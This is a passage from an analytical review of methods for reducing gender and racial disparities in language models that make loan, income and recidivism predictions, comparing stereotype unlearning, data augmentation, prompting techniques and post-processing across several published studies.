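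No published study appears to trace a bias from pretraining through fine-tuning to a criminal sentence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on COMPAS to predict re-arrest rather than propose sentences. Hofmann and colleagues compared models trained with and without human feedback. That training changes the weights but was not designed to teach sentencing.

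## What reduces the disparities: changing the pretrained model, the training data or the output

Steed and colleagues weakened RoBERTa's stereotypes before fine-tuning it to classify biographies, but this made almost no difference to the disparities. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with larger models and tabular data, including loan data. Their test is the most direct evidence so far on whether pretrained stereotypes affect predictions from tabular data.

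### Unlearning a stereotype

The researchers used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 0.780 and the other answer 0.220, an intrinsic gap of 0.560. Their method, fairness-aware concept unlearning, trains all the model's weights further to shrink this gap. It minimises

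total loss = −λ₁ × unlearning + λ₂ × learning + λ₃ × gap + λ₄ × drift

where the λs are positive numbers that set the importance of each term:

- Unlearning is −log P(stereotypical answer). Because of the minus sign in front of it, training lowers this answer's probability.
- Learning is −log P(other answer), so training raises that answer's probability.
- Gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is zero when they are equal.
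- Drift measures how far the model's predictions on unrelated questions have moved from those of the original model.

The first two terms keep shifting probability away from the stereotypical answer after the two answers are equally likely. Without the gap term, Gemma-2 gave the stereotypical answer a probability of 0.000 and the other answer 1.000, which reverses the stereotype instead of removing it. With all four terms, the gap fell to 0.059 in Llama, and the models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

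The published gaps are differences between average probabilities, so questions biased in opposite directions could partly cancel out. But the reduction was also significant in every model in a separate test of individual questions. The effect was weaker on other tests of gender stereotypes. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, Llama's gap fell from 0.616 to 0.427, and Phi-3's only from 0.631 to 0.600.

### How much of the change reached the decisions

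After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on Adult, German Credit and ACS Employment, which records whether each of 22,835 people in Utah had a job. They fine-tuned the original models in the same way, with no other measures against bias. The table gives the intrinsic gap and the equalized odds gaps between men and women. Here the equalized odds gap is the sum of the true-positive and false-positive gaps.

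| | Intrinsic gap | ACS Employment | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.560 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after unlearning | 0.059 | 0.265 | 0.280 | 0.240 |
| Gemma-2 2B, original | 0.614 | 0.258 | 0.315 | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2 2B, after unlearning | 0.092 | 0.244 | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini, original | 0.418 | 0.318 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Phi-3 Mini, after unlearning | 0.029 | 0.288 | 0.362 | 0.109 |

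The intrinsic gap fell by 85% to 93%, but the equalized odds gaps on ACS Employment and Adult fell by only 4% to 11%. Across the equalized odds gap, the demographic parity gap and the difference in accuracy between men and women, 23 of 27 comparisons improved and four worsened.

Three of those four were on German Credit, including the large rise in Llama's gap. But the fine-tuned models were right only 64% to 68% of the time on this dataset, while approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. So Llama's rise and the falls in the other two models mean little, even apart from the dataset's unreliable record of sex. Without German Credit, 17 of 18 comparisons improved, mostly by small amounts.

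These figures are averages over three random training-test splits of each dataset, published without standard deviations. For each split, the researchers trained for several passes through the data, kept the version with the highest test accuracy, and measured the gaps on the same test set. This slightly inflates the accuracy, but it doesn't obviously favour the models that had unlearned the stereotype, because the original models were selected the same way. However, a gap could easily vary by 0.02 from one pass to the next, which is as large as Llama's improvement on Adult.

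The main statistical test counts improvements regardless of size. Eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset improved on equalized odds, with a p-value of 0.019. That p-value matches a one-sided test that treats the nine results as independent, but they come from only three datasets.

The experiment also lacks a control model given the same amount of extra training on something unrelated to gender, so some of the improvement in the decisions might come from further training of any kind. The researchers found that training Llama on the drift term alone lowered its intrinsic gap from 0.560 to 0.398, even though the term is zero at the start and training on it should have changed almost nothing.

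Arzaghi and colleagues' results are reasonable evidence that gender stereotypes learned in pretraining contribute a little to unequal predictions. Most of the disparity remained after the stereotypes they targeted were nearly gone, so the disparity must come largely from the fine-tuning data or from associations their questions didn't cover.

Developers can also try to remove bias later, when they train a model to follow instructions. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning at this stage, which rewards good answers, perpetuates bias. It proposes equalizing the expected rewards for two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. The researchers collected about 2,500 such pairs and labelled each by whether the detail affects what a correct answer requires, a distinction a medical model would need. The method made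 answers more consistent within pairs without lowering their quality.

### Classical methods against prompting

A lender that wants fairer decisions could also avoid language models. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li and colleagues compared eight established ways of reducing bias in four kinds of conventional model with eight ways of choosing the 16 examples in each prompt for GPT-4o-mini. The six tasks came from Adult, COMPAS and the credit card data.

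On average, the classical methods had 48% smaller demographic parity gaps, 60% smaller equal opportunity gaps and 52% smaller equalized odds gaps. Their accuracy was 11% higher. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 and three other newer models on the Adult dataset did not change the overall result.

The averages give the most weight to the tasks with the largest gaps. On COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, the average parity gap was 0.116 for the classical methods and 0.389 for the prompting methods. Without that task, the classical methods' advantage on demographic parity falls from 48% to about 31%. The eight prompting methods also include choosing examples at random, which isn't designed to reduce bias, and flipping the examples' labels, which Liu and colleagues had already found reduces accuracy.

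Strong prompting methods and strong classical methods compare more evenly. On the Adult dataset, a prompting method that used a genetic algorithm to search for good sets of examples reached a parity gap of 0.088 between men and women, with 81.7% accuracy. Adversarial training, a classical method that penalises a model when a second model can guess a person's sex from the first model's predictions, did better on both measures, with a parity gap of 0.048 and 84.1% accuracy. But its equal opportunity gap was 0.218, compared with 0.028 for the prompting method.

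Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training sets, after applying one of three classical methods to the data. The gaps were 42% to 54% smaller than with prompting. Across 18 comparisons, which included ordinary fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models had smaller average gaps than the classical methods in 11, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Fine-tuning cost about $8 and took just over an hour for each task and method, so a lender would pay more without a confirmed fairness benefit.

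### Balanced test sets

Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting. Li and colleagues found that these studies often used test sets with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of high and low earners within each group. They tested the same eight prompting methods on balanced sets of this kind and on random samples, each with 512 people from the Adult dataset. The average parity gap between men and women was 0.065 on the balanced sets and 0.150 on the random samples. For race, the gaps were 0.042 and 0.106.

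Part of this increase is expected. Actual incomes differ between the groups in a random sample but not in a balanced one, and even a model that makes no mistakes reproduces that difference. A lender's applicants won't be balanced, so a parity gap measured on a balanced set is a poor guide to the gap in the lender's approval rates.

Balancing should have much less effect on the equal opportunity gap, which compares only people with a favourable true outcome. For sex, that gap hardly changed (0.086 on the balanced sets and 0.080 on the random ones). For race, it rose from 0.076 on the balanced sets to 0.162 on the random ones. The balanced sets contain 128 high earners from each group, but a random sample of 512 people from Adult probably contains only about a dozen high earners from the disadvantaged racial group. Chance can produce large gaps in a group that small, so this rise is weaker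 evidence that the balanced sets had hidden a real disparity.

### Why the two studies leave different impressions

Arzaghi and colleagues found that, even before unlearning, their fine-tuned language models had smaller disparities than logistic regression, a conventional method, in 17 of 27 comparisons. Their study and Li and colleagues' compare different things, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. The table shows demographic parity gaps between men and women on the Adult dataset.

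| | No mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Arzaghi and colleagues: logistic regression | 0.326 | 0.333 (augmented data) |
| Arzaghi and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.308 | 0.303 (unlearning) |
| Li and colleagues: conventional models | 0.181 | 0.108 (average of eight methods) |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.168 | 0.104 (average of three methods) |

Without mitigation, the language model and the conventional models had similar gaps in both studies. For their main result, Li and colleagues compare a prompted language model with conventional models whose bias has been reduced. Arzaghi and colleagues compare a fine-tuned language model with logistic regression, and the only mitigation they tried on logistic regression didn't help on Adult. The gaps in the first two rows are also much larger than those in the last two, so the studies must have prepared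 the data differently.

Logistic regression was also a weak baseline on ACS Employment. Its parity gap was 0.215, compared with 0.047 to 0.075 for the fine-tuned language models, and its accuracy was only 70%, compared with 75% to 77%. One likely reason is that employment rises and then falls with age, which a simple linear model can't represent. Boosted trees can represent this pattern, so a comparison with them would have better tested whether the language models' fairness was unusual.

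### Changing the training data

The augmented data in the table came from counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training record with the person's sex changed and the label kept. If a man repaid his loan, his copy is a woman who also repaid, so men and women in the enlarged file repay equally often. Arzaghi and colleagues also adjusted related columns, which avoids records such as a woman listed as a "Husband".

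Augmentation teaches a model that sex itself doesn't predict the outcome, but the model can still learn that people who work long hours earn more. If the women in the test set work fewer hours than the men, its predictions for the two groups will still differ. This may be why augmentation did not reduce logistic regression's parity gap on the Adult dataset.

On Adult, augmentation had uneven effects on fine-tuned language models. Phi-3's equalized odds gap fell from 0.399 to 0.305, and its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.4%. Llama's gap barely changed, from 0.300 to 0.298. Gemma's published results are identical to three decimal places with and without augmentation, so either augmentation had no effect or the results were copied incorrectly.

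Augmentation doubles the number of training records, which roughly doubles the training time. On the German Credit dataset, it also lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on the models' frozen embeddings by seven to ten percentage points.

Augmentation and unlearning sometimes worked much better together. With frozen Llama embeddings on ACS Employment, unlearning reduced the parity gap from 0.084 to 0.071, augmentation reduced it to 0.080, and both together reduced it to 0.014. The pattern was the same for the other two models. But with LoRA fine-tuning of Llama, the two methods together only reduced the gap from 0.051 to 0.050. Fine-tuning may let a model relearn a disparity from the records, although the augmented records should have made that harder.

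Resampling changes how often each record appears in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that repeating women's records at random did not help. Changing the relation between the group and the outcome is more promising. Correlation tuning, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested, adjusts the data to weaken that relation. With GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on COMPAS, it cut the racial parity gap from 0.432 to 0.117, while the F1 score fell only from 0.670 to 0.664. On the Adult dataset, however, it reduced the gap between men and women only from 0.168 to 0.161.

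Another method estimates how much of each feature a person's sex predicts and removes that part. It cut the same Adult gap to 0.017, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.7%. The model's average recall across the two outcomes was 0.574, close to the 0.5 it would get by giving everyone the same answer. Much of the reduction in the gap probably comes from predicting a high income for very few people of either sex.

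### Fair instructions, examples and soft prompts

These methods need a sizeable training set, so a lender with few labelled loans can't rely on them. Cherepanova and colleagues tested ways of making a prompted model fairer, mostly using 50 labelled records to check accuracy.

They began with handwritten instructions, such as telling the model to ignore sex or to favour men and women equally often. None worked reliably across models. They then had the language model write its own instructions. In each of 100 rounds, they showed it the fairest instruction so far and two others, along with the shares of men and women who had received a favourable prediction under each. The model then wrote a new instruction.

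A second method added the records of similar people to the prompt as examples. For a woman's record, the researchers chose the most similar women and labelled each example with the model's own zero-shot prediction. They varied the share of favourable examples separately for women and men, trying 36 combinations. Showing more favourable examples for women raised the share of women who received a favourable prediction, but not when the researchers chose the examples at random.

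The third method, soft prompt tuning, adds 50 trainable embeddings to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. These embeddings start from the words of the task instructions, but training can move them to values that match no real word. The training minimises

loss = error against the model's zero-shot predictions + 0.5 × |average P(favourable) for men − average P(favourable) for women|

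The first part keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the second brings the two groups closer together. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on the Adult dataset. Both fairness measures are ratios between the sexes, so 1 means parity.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Optimized instruction | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
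| Chosen examples | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Soft prompt | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The chosen examples brought Mistral close to parity and lowered its accuracy by three points. The soft prompt lowered accuracy by eight points, leaving the model slightly less accurate than it would have been if it had predicted a low income for everyone, since about 76% of the people in Adult have low incomes. On a different task, predicting who has public health insurance, an optimized instruction raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.49 to 0.94 and lowered accuracy by only one point.

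Improving one fairness measure can worsen another. With Llama 3 8B on Adult, an optimized instruction raised the parity ratio from 0.78 to 0.94 without changing accuracy, but lowered the equalized odds ratio from 0.90 to 0.79.

The parity figures are probably also too favourable, because the researchers used the test set itself to choose the fairest prompts. A lender could choose prompts the same way for a fixed set of applicants, since measuring demographic parity doesn't require labels, but those prompts may be less fair to the next set. Choosing examples by sex deliberately treats men and women differently, which could be unlawful in lending.

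*SMITE* (Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2025) reduced that risk of overfitting by checking candidate examples on similar people from the training set, whose outcomes were known. Its algorithm handles 20 people at a time and searches for examples that minimise the average of the error rate and the parity gap. On Adult, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's parity gap from 0.172 with random examples to 0.133, while accuracy stayed at 74.0%. The main drawback is computing time, because ten rounds of search can require 210 calls to the model before it makes any prediction for the 20 people.

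A model can also revise its own predictions. Cherepanova and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet batches of 40 people and told it to change some answers when the shares of favourable predictions for men and women differed by more than 15 percentage points. On the Adult dataset, the parity ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.98, but accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. Two similar applicants could also get different decisions because they were in different batches.

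### Correcting the output of a closed model

Post-processing adjusts a model's finished predictions, so it works even when a company withholds the model's weights. The simplest form reverses some decisions close to the cut-off. With the conventional models that Li and colleagues tested on the Adult dataset, this method reduced the parity gap between men and women from 0.181 to 0.036. But accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.6%, and the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.096 to 0.157.

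*Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) describes a method that changes the sensitive attributes in a record, compares the model's answers for the altered versions with its answer for the original, and corrects predictions that seem unfair. When Llama 3 predicted whether defendants would reoffend, this improved fairness between racial groups by up to 27 percentage points. The method requires extra calls to the model for each decision, and it can't detect bias that works through details it leaves unchanged, such as a postcode.

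Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, dealt with such proxies by asking the model to guess the person's group. On Adult, they removed sex and race from each record and asked for the probability of a high income. They then asked how likely the person was to be a woman, first assuming a high income and then assuming a low one. Suppose the three answers are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5:

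| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Man | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |

A small classifier takes these four numbers, after a correction based on labelled records, and makes the final decision. Its training limits the gap between groups. The lender chooses how strict the limit is, and a stricter limit usually reduces accuracy more.

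Xian and colleagues compared methods across all these settings using a score that rewards accuracy most when the gap is small. With fewer than about 1,000 labelled records from Adult, their method scored higher than fair classifiers trained on the original columns or on the language model's embeddings. With more records, its score levelled off and the other methods overtook it, probably because four numbers leave out too much about each person.

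The guesses about group membership usually improved the results. But on COMPAS, the model could barely infer race from the remaining columns. A classifier trained on the model's answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.66, where chance is 0.5, and leaving out the guesses about race did not make the results worse.
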